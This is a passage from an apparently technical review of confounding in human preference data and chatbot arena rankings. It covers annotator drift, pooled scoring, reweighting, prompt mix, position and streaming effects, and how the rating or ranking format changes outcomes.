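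Shared working conditions can also make a data set look more informative than it is. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of annotators by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes any estimate less certain, but it neither causes nor removes the average shift of fδ.

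The idea that exposure to distressing material makes annotators prefer validating answers is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and the labelling of harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of a changed state among people who compare answers. If the hypothesis is right, they say, the preference should grow with an annotator's exposure and be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness. They say the hypothesis loses support if preferences stay stable within a session and across dates once researchers account for topics, models and instructions. Testing the link with exposure requires annotators' work histories, which developers rarely publish.

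### Standards that rise over time

The evidence that annotators' standards drift is much stronger. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share across the whole platform barely changed, because better models kept being added while people became harder to please.

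The researchers describe a vote with a simple threshold. If q_A and q_B are the qualities that the voter perceives in the two answers, and r is the lowest quality that the voter accepts, then the vote is "both are bad" whenever

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

A rise in r produces more such votes, but so can harder prompts, poorer service from a model's provider, or different voters. To separate a change in individual voters from a change in who votes, Chen and colleagues compared 24,508 voter identifiers with their own earlier votes and found a rise of 1.90 points a month. Among the few who judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a wider margin of error. People who joined later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month. The identifiers are network-based, so some may cover a household or an office, but that wouldn't easily explain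 why all three comparisons show a rise.

Prompts are a more serious alternative, because the public log doesn't contain their text. Adjusting for language, difficulty tags and other recorded features reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Chen and colleagues report that unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as influential as the recorded ones to remove the trend. But this assumes that all prompt features together explain only 1.3 times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded ones do, and the recorded ones explain just 2%. A more demanding version assumes that prompts explain 10% of the variation and that recorded and unrecorded features are equally influential. The rise is then 0.98 points a month, which is still substantial.

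This drift affects absolute verdicts much more than choices between two answers. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The 95% interval for the change in the stronger model's share ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. That rules out a large reordering on average, but it allows a change larger than the 1-point margin by which the leader of a close ranking may win, and opposite changes in individual pairs can cancel out in the average. The order was also less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during months with few votes.

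Studies that ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable therefore can't safely compare models rated in different months. At the 2024 rate of 1.91 points a month, a model rated in August would look about 13 points worse than an equally good one rated in January. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some frozen models in the evaluation as a reference. An analyst measures how verdicts on these models change each month and subtracts that change from the verdicts on other models. They tested this on eighteen unchanged models, estimating the monthly drift for each from pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

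The correction works as long as the drift is common to all the models, but it doesn't reveal the cause. Voters may have raised their threshold or learned to notice more flaws. Removing the drift also isn't always right. If people now need better answers than they did in 2023, a measure of present satisfaction should reflect that.

### What a pooled score averages

When nobody records annotators' traits, states or standards, the formula that turns votes into scores averages over them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such factors "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the votes but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others.

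The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of annotators are lay people who rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% are experts who rank them B, C, A. Each annotator votes consistently, and every pair comes up equally often:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

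Most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C, but the pooled model gives B the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. If a share p of annotators are lay and prefer A to both other answers, A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A comes first only when more than two thirds of annotators are lay. In a direct comparison of A and B, just over half would be enough. The share of lay annotators at which A and B tie therefore depends on which other answers are in the data, as well as on the two being compared.

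The proof assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random. If annotators mostly compared A with B, A could rank first again. The ranking from real data can therefore depend on both the mix of annotators and how often each pair is compared, unless the analyst corrects for the latter.

Pooling also discards how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, 80% of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for poorer students. Suppose the information lowers the benefit to each high-income student by 1 unit and raises it for each poorer student by 10 (invented values). It then brings an average gain of 1.2 units per student but loses the vote by 80% to 20%. They proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such votes, even with unlimited data. The order by votes does match the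 order by average benefit when the hidden factors add similar, independent noise to every answer. Giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme demands outvote everyone else.

A pooled win rate of 60% can mean that 60% of people always prefer A or that everybody prefers A 60% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* reports a related failure in trained reward models, which did not distinguish unanimous agreement from the majority view of a divided group. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some votes rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% when the two were combined.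 The drop signalled that the combined data lacked a relevant factor, but an analyst could not have identified that factor from the drop alone.

### Reweighting the annotators

When a data set does record a trait, the standard correction in survey research is post-stratification, which weights each annotator by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the opening example, lay annotators get a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and experts get 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The weighted win rate is then 43.1%, the correct value. But the estimate is less precise because a few experts carry most of the weight, so 1,000 votes are only about as informative as 390 unweighted ones.

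In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested an adjustment that copies the labels of underrepresented annotators. The task was to detect offensive language, and the simulated annotators were either lenient or strict. Strict annotators made up half the population but only a third of the sample, so the researchers duplicated all their labels. A model trained on the adjusted data predicted the share of people who would find a post offensive about as well as one trained on a representative sample. The adjustment helped less with hate speech, which was rare in the data. Conditions were favourable because the annotators' type was known and was the only source of difference between them. Eckman and colleagues point out that real applications need accurate population figures and recorded traits that correlate with the labels.

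HUMAINE's ranking uses the same principle, with census shares for age, ethnicity and politics. This can correct for a sample with too many young people, but not for one with too many experts unless expertise correlates with the recorded traits. Suppose an analyst in the opening example knows only the annotators' ages. Half the annotators are under 40, and 90% of that group are lay. The other half are older, and 70% of them are lay. Even if the target population were entirely over 40, reweighting by age would lower the lay share only to 70%, and A would still appear to win with 53.9% of the votes. If the target population's true lay share is 30%, A's correct share of the votes is 43.1%.

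Weighting also works only if the annotators in each group resemble the people they represent. A 70-year-old who does paid tasks online may judge chatbots quite differently from most 70-year-olds, and a larger weight only increases that person's influence. If the sample contains no experts, weighting cannot add their views. Some published data cannot be weighted by group at all. Jha had hoped to compare groups of annotators in HelpSteer2, a widely used collection of ratings, but it contains only combined scores, with no indication of who gave them.

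## Which prompts are judged

Even with the right mix of annotators, a comparison depends on the prompts. When people write their own, their aims shape both the question and their judgement of the answers. A developer who chooses the mix of prompts determines which models' strengths count. An arena has both problems, because each visitor judges answers to their own prompt and the visitors together determine the mix.

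### Aims that shape both the prompt and the vote

An annotator's aim can affect both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. Someone trying to catch a chatbot misbehaving may ask how to hack a phone and prefer a refusal, while someone who wants help asks other things and dislikes refusals. In one part of HH-RLHF, a data set Anthropic released in 2022, annotators sought help and judged helpfulness, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged harmlessness. The data therefore don't show how a person who sincerely wants help would judge answers to a dangerous-looking prompt, such as a pharmacist's question about a lethal dose.

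Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what this gap does to reward models. They used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so that each pair of answers had a label for both aims. If C is the annotator's aim and type(X) is the part of the data set that the prompt came from, one parameter measures how often the two match:

$$\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = C)$$

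At ρ = 1, aim and prompt type always coincide, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5 they are unrelated, as they would be if annotators received prompts at random. The researchers built six training sets, with ρ rising from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each contained 30,000 comparisons, half for each aim.

They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the annotator's aim but not the prompt type. The "base" model takes the aim as one more input next to the text. The "multihead" model first turns the text into a set of features without using the aim, then scores those features with a separate output for each aim. The "adversarial" model adds a network that predicts the aim from the features, and its training penalises features that make this prediction easy. The penalty is meant to remove features that merely identify the type of prompt. The table gives the percentage of votes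 that each model predicted correctly on new examples:

| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

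When aim and prompt type coincided fully (ρ = 1), all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on matched cases was as high as at any other setting, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would see no problem. The adversarial model did best on mismatched cases at every other value of ρ but worst at ρ = 1, where it had no mismatched examples to learn from. Confounding explains only part of the gap between matched and mismatched cases. Even at ρ = 0.5, the adversarial model scored 2.6 points lower on mismatched cases, perhaps because their labels are synthetic.

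Every model in this experiment received the aim, so it was not hidden. But at ρ = 1 the data violated positivity, the identifying assumption that every combination of aim and type has some chance of appearing. Recording people's aims would therefore not be enough to fix a data set in which each aim comes with its own prompts. A few mismatched examples helped a good deal, though. With a tenth of the examples mismatched, the adversarial model reached 58.9%, more than half the way from 53.5% to the 63.7% it achieved when aim and type were unrelated.

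These results concern reward models. In a blind comparison of two finished models, an annotator's aim, like any other trait, can modify the result but not bias it. The risk of bias returns if a reward model replaces the human judge. Suppose people would prefer A in 70% of mismatched cases, and a reward model predicts 54% of their votes correctly, whichever model they prefer. It would give A 0.54 × 70% + 0.46 × 30% = 51.6% of wins. A's lead would almost vanish but not reverse. A reversal needs errors that favour B, which could happen if the reward model had learned to reward refusals and B refused more often.

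### Feedback from ordinary use

Developers can also train models on feedback such as clicks and forum votes, which people leave while doing other things. In these data, the circumstances in which a text appeared can matter as much as the prompt. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, examined a Stack Exchange forum about academic life, where answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays. Question scores showed the same pattern and rose and fell with page views, so heavier traffic is a likelier cause than better writing.

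To see whether a model would learn this pattern, Loghmani put "Happy Monday!" at the start of every Monday answer. Loghmani first trained a small model to imitate the forum's answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. This second step raised the share of replies containing "Monday" from 9.1% to 11.8%, and "Happy" from 13.7% to 21.2%. The two answers in a pair were sometimes posted on different days, so the day could confound the comparison.

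The signal behind this change was weak. In pairs where only one answer came from a Monday, that answer scored higher 958 times and lower 887 times. If the day made no difference and the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Training can thus amplify an imbalance that an analyst might dismiss as noise.

Loghmani also used headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, which had shown different headlines for the same story to different visitors. Loghmani trained one model on the experiments' results and another on a single headline per experiment and its click rate, as if the site had kept only an ordinary log. On new experiments, the first model scored 0.82 and the second 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confounding may not explain the whole difference, because the second model was trained on only about 26%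 as many headlines.

Part of the problem was that click rates for all headlines rose and fell together from month to month. Held-out log data contain the same swings, so they are a poor check on whether a model has learned them. Loghmani found that the settings with the lowest error on held-out log data did not best predict the experiments. The best predictions required a much stronger penalty against fitting the log closely.

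Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates the effect of a recorded confounder and subtracts it from each score before training. In a simulation with sports headlines, the score was the headline's sentiment plus 0.1 times the popularity of its topic. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, on the assumption that sad events draw more readers. One more unit of sentiment then changed the score by 1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05, so a real benefit looked like a slight harm. A model trained on the raw scores produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the initial 0.48. Giving the reward model popularity as an input raised this to 0.52 at best, while DeconfoundLM reached 0.85. The method requires that the confounder's effect simply add to the effect of the text. It also requires that the confounder be recorded, which is possible for a topic's popularity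 but rare for a reader's reason for clicking.

Other researchers build the adjustment into preference training itself. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a standard formula for removing confounding by a recorded factor U:

$$P(L \mid do(x,y,y')) = \sum_u P(L \mid x,y,y',u)\,P(u)$$

The "do" means that a researcher sets the prompt and answers instead of letting people's circumstances determine them. The formula takes the vote that each group u would give on these texts and averages over the groups. The groups are the two aims in HH-RLHF and 18 discussion communities in SHP, a collection of about 385,000 comparisons from Reddit. With the largest model tested, the method predicted 62.9% of held-out votes correctly on HH-RLHF, compared with 60.2% for ordinary DPO, and 64.5% on SHP, compared with 58.6%.

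Those gains are weak evidence that the method removes confounding, because the test examples came from the same two data sets, with the same link between group and prompt. For HH-RLHF, the formula also needs help-seekers' votes on prompts meant to provoke harm, and those votes don't exist. The training procedure attaches each group's tag to every prompt in turn but keeps the original vote. It therefore assumes that the other group would have voted the same way, which is uncertain. Le and colleagues assume they have recorded every confounder, but acknowledge that the adjustment may be incomplete if important ones remain hidden. Differences in expertise within a Reddit community would be one example.

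*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) infers hidden groups instead of using recorded ones, in the related task of recommending items to users. It uses soft clustering, which gives each example a degree of membership in several clusters. This could help when nobody recorded the relevant factor, but clusters can only reflect factors that leave traces in the data, and they may not match the confounder.

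### Rankings by kind of prompt

Randomly drawing the models and hiding their names does nothing to settle which prompts should count. Arena publishes separate rankings for some kinds of prompt, and on 22 November 2026 they put Meta's Muse Wonder and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in different orders. The last column converts each gap into a win rate on the chess convention:

| Prompts | Muse Wonder | Claude Opus 5.5 | Implied win rate of Muse Wonder |
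|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT services | 1,545 | 1,534 | 51.6% |
| All text prompts | 1,512 | 1,507 | 50.7% |
| Creative writing | 1,488 | 1,518 | 45.7% |

Muse Wonder was ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in Arena's software ranking and behind it in the creative writing ranking. Its small overall lead partly reflects what visitors asked, since the software ranking used about 3.1 million votes and the creative writing ranking 1.5 million. If users asked only these two kinds of question, Claude Opus 5.5 would lead once creative writing made up more than about 27% of prompts, according to the break-even calculation used earlier for annotators.

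The 30-point gap in creative writing is more robust than the 11-point gap in software. Small gaps can change quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 14 points in creative writing on 20 November and by 7 two days later, though the total number of votes had grown by only 0.4%. Narrow categories are noisier still. In December 2025, the top model in Arena's French ranking had 179 votes and a margin of error of ±47 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

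A category ranking also mixes the effects of prompts and people, as comparisons between professions do. Claude Opus 5.5 might lead in creative writing because of the tastes of the people who ask for stories. To test this, a researcher would have to have people who normally ask about software judge responses to some of the same creative prompts.

Someone who wants a particular model to rise can change the mix of prompts in its favor. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested "strategic prompting", which adds prompts of a kind that suits the chosen model. With the additions capped at about 10% of all battles, models climbed up to 15 places. Adding Hungarian prompts moved Reka Core, a 2024 model, from 33rd to 18th, and as few as 500 added prompts changed some ranks. Selecting prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics moved models by up to 14 places, and an arena would find these prompts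 harder to tell from ordinary traffic than a sudden cluster of Hungarian ones. Most of the examples come from the middle of the table, where a small change in score can move a model past many others.

### Reweighting to a stated mix

Post-stratification, the correction for an unrepresentative mix of annotators, works for prompts too. If w_k is A's win rate on prompts of kind k and π_k is the share of such prompts in the target population, the reweighted win rate is

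$$W = \sum_k \pi_k w_k$$

With the win rates in the table, Muse Wonder would win 51.0% of votes in a population with 10% creative and 90% software prompts, but 48.1% if 60% were creative. These figures treat the two categories as separate and their win rates as exact. Stating the mix lets readers who disagree with it substitute their own.

Categories are crude, since "software" covers both a beginner's homework and repairing a bank's payment system. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead trains a language model to take a prompt and predict each ranked model's Bradley-Terry score on it. An analyst can run it on a sample of prompts from the target population and average the predicted win rates. The analyst should average win rates rather than scores, because converting an average of log-odds to a win rate doesn't generally give the average win rate.

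Reweighting can't supply votes on prompts that are missing from the data. Lin and colleagues weight each reader's rating of a text by the probability that the new model would write the text, divided by the probability that the experiment showed it. The weight is undefined if the experiment had no chance of showing the text. The same problem applies to prompts. Doubling the weight of medical questions from healthy students doesn't add any questions from patients. Prompts with confidential records may also be missing, because few people would paste them into a public website. Lin and colleagues add a model that predicts the missing ratings, and they prove that the combined estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct. But the proof still requires the experiment to cover the texts that the new model would write.

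An analyst can at least calculate how much the missing prompts could matter. Suppose A wins 60% of votes on the kinds of prompt in the data, and another kind makes up 20% of the target population. A's overall win rate must then lie between 48% and 68%. B comes out ahead only if A wins less than 10% of votes on the missing kind, so A's lead could survive almost any plausible result there. If A wins just 51% on the recorded kinds, B comes out ahead if A wins less than 46% on the missing kind, so the ranking depends on prompts that nobody has judged.

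### Prompts people choose and prompts they receive

The gold standard, according to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, is to assign prompts and answers at random across a representative population. People's aims then don't affect which texts they read, so a reward model trained on their votes can learn how people with different aims judge the same texts.

The argument for letting people write their own prompts is that it is more realistic. Loghmani notes that surveys and paid labelling can introduce bias because their setting is artificial. A tenant who asks about a dispute with their landlord can tell whether an answer addresses the clause that worried them, while someone assigned the same question has no such dispute and may choose the answer that sounds more confident. People also judge answers to their own questions in ordinary use. Randomly assigning prompts would remove the link between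 a person's aim and their prompt, which is part of the situation that a claim about ordinary use describes.

Realism therefore matters more than random assignment when comparing two finished models for people like those who voted. Random assignment matters more when the votes will train a reward model, because that model will score answers without information about the aims of the people who wrote the prompts. It also matters for general claims about answers, such as the claim that people like technical detail.

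A study can combine the two by letting people write their own prompts and showing some of the same prompts and answers to a second, randomly chosen person. If the writers preferred A in 60% of cases and the second judges in 52%, the 8-point difference would estimate the effect of judging one's own prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking annotators for short reasons, which would record part of their aims. In their simulation, a tenth of mismatched examples recovered over half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the share of prompts shown to a second person could be small. However, the simulation had only two aims, both recorded, and an arena's visitors have many more.

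## How the interface shapes the vote

The same person can judge the same two answers differently depending on how a website displays them and which buttons it offers. Some interface effects, such as a confusing layout, affect both models equally, while others favor one model and can reverse the result. An advantage for the left side of the screen affects both models equally if they appear there equally often; otherwise, it favors the model that appears there more.

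### Left and right

Let θ be the log-odds that A beats B when the side has no influence, and let b be the bonus, also in log-odds, that an answer gets for appearing on the left. A's log-odds are then θ + b on the left and θ − b on the right. Write σ for the Bradley-Terry formula that turns log-odds into a probability. If A appears on each side half the time, its win rate differs from 50% by

$$\tfrac12\left[\sigma(\theta+b)+\sigma(\theta-b)\right]-\tfrac12=\tfrac12\left[\sigma(b+\theta)-\sigma(b-\theta)\right]$$

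Since σ is strictly increasing, the right-hand side is positive exactly when θ is positive. So a bonus of any size can't reverse the order of the models while the sides are balanced.

A bonus for appearing on the left can reverse a comparison when the models don't appear there equally often. Suppose B is slightly better, with θ = −0.1, so that A would win 47.5% of votes without the bonus. If the left side adds 0.8 to a model's log-odds of winning and A appears there 70% of the time, A wins 0.7 × 66.8% + 0.3 × 28.9% = 55.4% of votes. With balanced sides, A would win 47.9%. It takes the lead once it appears on the left more than about 56% of the time.

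The proof assumes that θ and b are the same for every vote. If the bonus is larger on some prompts than others, the comparison can reverse even when each model appears equally often on each side. In an invented example, people prefer B on short prompts (θ = −0.4), where the left answer gets no bonus (b = 0), and prefer A on long prompts (θ = 0.5), where it gets a large one (b = 2). With equal numbers of short and long prompts, A would win 51.2% of votes without the bonus but wins only 47.7% with it, because the bonus shrinks A's lead on long prompts without affecting B's lead on short ones. An analyst who has recorded which side each answer appeared on can correct for this by estimating the bonus separately for each kind of prompt.

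On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found no overall preference for a side. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of about 137,000 decisive votes, and between 49.6% and 50.7% in each of the site's four modes. Chance would move the overall figure by about 0.3 points either way, so any average advantage there is tiny. This may not hold on other sites, since Arena found an advantage for the left answer in the battles it inserted into ongoing chats.

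Position biases automated judges much more strongly. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four AI judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders, and required them to pick a winner. Depending on the judge, they chose the same slot both times, and so contradicted themselves, in 24% to 53% of pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that when AI systems chose between texts, order decided a median of 40% of items. Every pair appeared in both orders, so the net effect was to pull results towards 50%, as the formula predicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that position bias was more noticeable between models of similar quality and could almost disappear between very unequal ones. Showing a model more often in one position is therefore most dangerous among the close scores at the top of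 a ranking.

### Speed and streaming

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. Arena designers have worried that people would favor faster answers. *compar:IA* (2026) lists response time among the possible biases in the French data, and *BigCodeArena* (2025), about a programming arena, warns that users might prefer a faster answer even when it is worse.

The best evidence so far suggests that an answer is less likely to win when it appears all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studies Compar:IA, which began storing recent answers in March 2026 to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either replayed the stored answer or had the model write a new one. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds and the median new answer in 4.3 seconds. In decisive votes, replayed answers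 won less often than new ones would have, by an estimated 25.8 points, with a standard error of 4.4.

The difference remains when the wording is identical. For the 265 stored texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the text won 57% of those votes when it was streamed and 29% when it was replayed. Voters also called the replayed text superficial or incorrect more often, and complete less often. People may infer that less work went into an instant answer, or they may find streamed text easier to follow. The data can't separate these explanations.

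The website caches answers, so replaying them becomes a confounder if it happens to one model more than another. This is quite possible, because the site is more likely to have a stored answer from a model it draws more often. In the experiment, replayed answers won 22% of decisive votes against fresh ones. If models A and B were equally good and the site replayed A's answer in 10% of their battles but never B's, A would win 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 22% = 47.2% of decisive votes, which would put it about 20 Elo points behind. The 22% comes from repeated prompts, many of them short questions such as the capital of France, and the figure might differ for original prompts.

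A model's own slowness is a mediator, because the model (or the company running it) causes the delay and users experience it in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues studied days when a provider was busy, which slowed streamed answers for reasons unrelated to the visitor's question, and detected no effect on votes. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large gain from slowness but not a loss big enough to reorder closely ranked models. Each doubling did make visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, an effect that votes can't capture when both answers are equally slow.

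An arena can keep a faster model from gaining an advantage by showing both answers only once both are ready. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in a tool that offers programmers two pieces of code, and also randomised which appeared on top. The slower model still determined how long programmers waited, and they were less likely to choose either suggestion as the wait grew. The team therefore selected fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Speed still affected which pairs people judged, even though it no longer favoured one answer within a pair.

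### Ties and suggested answers

Adding a tie button can reverse the order of two models, even though the button is the same for both. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons people slightly prefer A in 600 and clearly prefer B in 400. If they must choose, A wins 60%. If they can call a tie and do so for half of the slight preferences, A wins 300 and B wins 400, so A's win rate excluding ties falls to 43%. Counting each tie as half a win for each model raises A's rate only to 45%. The button changes what the votes measure, from how often each model is better to how often it is noticeably better.

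Some annotation tools also suggest an answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of these suggestions on 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes of conversations about health and city life. Some workers saw labels suggested by an AI model and others saw none. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made workers feel more confident, and workers followed them often enough to change the distribution of labels. When the researchers graded AI models' labelling against the assisted labels, the models scored significantly higher.

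The same mechanism could produce differential error in preference data, although labelling themes differs from choosing between two answers. Suppose A would win 48% of unaided votes, and an assistant recommends A in 65% of comparisons because it is biased towards A's style. If annotators follow the assistant in a random fifth of their votes, A wins 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 65% = 51.4%. Hiding the models' names wouldn't prevent this, since the assistant can still respond to the style of the text.

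### Ratings against rankings

Researchers can ask people which of two answers is better, or ask them to rate each answer alone and then compare the ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tried both methods on the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model from that year. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better answer in each pair or marked the two as equal. The two methods disagreed on about 58% of 500 pairs according to the paper's introduction, or 59% according to its detailed results.

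Most of the disagreements behind that figure are mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other produced "equal". The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, though this is a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

Different people used each format, so part of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between annotators. Bansal and colleagues measured how well a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others within the ranking format, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found a score of 62.7%. Applying the same rule to their comparison of ratings with rankings gives almost the same score, 40.6% + 0.5 × 45% = 63.1%. The benchmark is imperfect because it compares one person with a majority, while the comparison between formats uses two group verdicts, which should agree more. Even so, much of the 58% disagreement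 could have appeared without any change of format.

They also tested whether the format changes which model wins. They trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People then compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to Alpaca's win rate:

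| Reward model trained on | Gain when people ranked answers | Gain when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The order flipped, but the second lead was only 0.7 points (rounded to 4% against 5% in the introduction). With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the methods were effectively tied when people gave ratings. The evidence suggests that a lead of about 6 points shrank or vanished, not that it reversed. Confirming a true lead of 1 point would take nearly 20,000 independent comparisons per method.

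*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) supports the broader claim that format matters, though it used AI judges and did not repeat this human test of two methods. Rewriting the losing answer in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering made the judges switch to it in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of comparisons between separate scores. When two answers followed all their instructions equally well, separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing the answers directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%. Separate scores may be less affected by these changes partly because they are coarse, but a coarse scale can also miss real differences.

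In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), human annotators judged 612 pairs of images in both formats. They agreed more in their direct choices than in the choices implied by their ratings, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Higher agreement doesn't show that the direct choices were right, since the same feature can distract many people, but it does mean that ratings aren't simply the more careful format.

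### Choices that people do not recognise

Asking annotators to explain their votes may not catch bad ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people, who each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a page displayed the chosen answer and asked for reasons. Four times per person, the page secretly displayed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 people missed all four. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

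The 91% figure probably overstates how often swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's written reasons explicitly mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning the swap. The page also omitted the other answer, so participants had to spot the change from memory.

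The result means that explanations are a weak check on recorded labels. If a software fault credited some of B's wins to A, annotators asked to justify those labels might do so without complaint. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose collecting short reasons as a guide to annotators' aims, but such reasons are less reliable than the proposal would require. The result doesn't mean that 91% of votes are arbitrary. Participants voted before each swap and nobody asked them to vote again, so the experiment didn't measure whether their preferences were stable.

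Corrupted labels can be hard to spot after training too. When Wu randomly flipped 10% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, a small reward model's accuracy on clean test votes fell by only 0.9 points. Flipping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, while the same reduction in a larger reward model took about 33%. These flips were random, but a developer who monitors only accuracy could also overlook a fault that consistently favoured one of the AI models being compared.

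### A bias or another question

The potential vote L(x; y, y′) depends on a prompt and two answers. If format matters, it needs another argument, f, for how the interface displays the answers and poses the question. Saying that A beats B without specifying f is then incomplete. Someone choosing between two services resembles an annotator who sees both answers, while someone who already uses one service sees only its answers and is closer to an annotator who rates a single answer. Both results can therefore be correct if A wins in one format and B wins in the other.

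This argument doesn't excuse every interface effect. People who claim that model A is better don't mean that it is better only when its answer appears on the left, or when the website hasn't cached its answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that a person who chooses one option in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, but object to training models on variation caused by surface wording or presentation order. They also cite a 1971 finding that people may choose one option but give the other a higher number, so such reversals aren't limited to AI answers or careless crowdworkers.

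Bias is easier to identify when the researcher knows the right answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied choices between sequences of actions with a fixed underlying reward. Changes to the interface and to people's training shifted the preferences they expressed. Conversations rarely have a known reward, so an analyst must decide in advance which parts of the format count as part of the claim being tested.

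The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, or showing each pair in both orders equally often, ideally to different people. Bansal and colleagues were stricter with their AI judge, running every pair in both orders and recording "equal" when the verdict changed. To control for differences in delivery, an arena can display every answer at the same pace, or record caching and streaming and adjust for them, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

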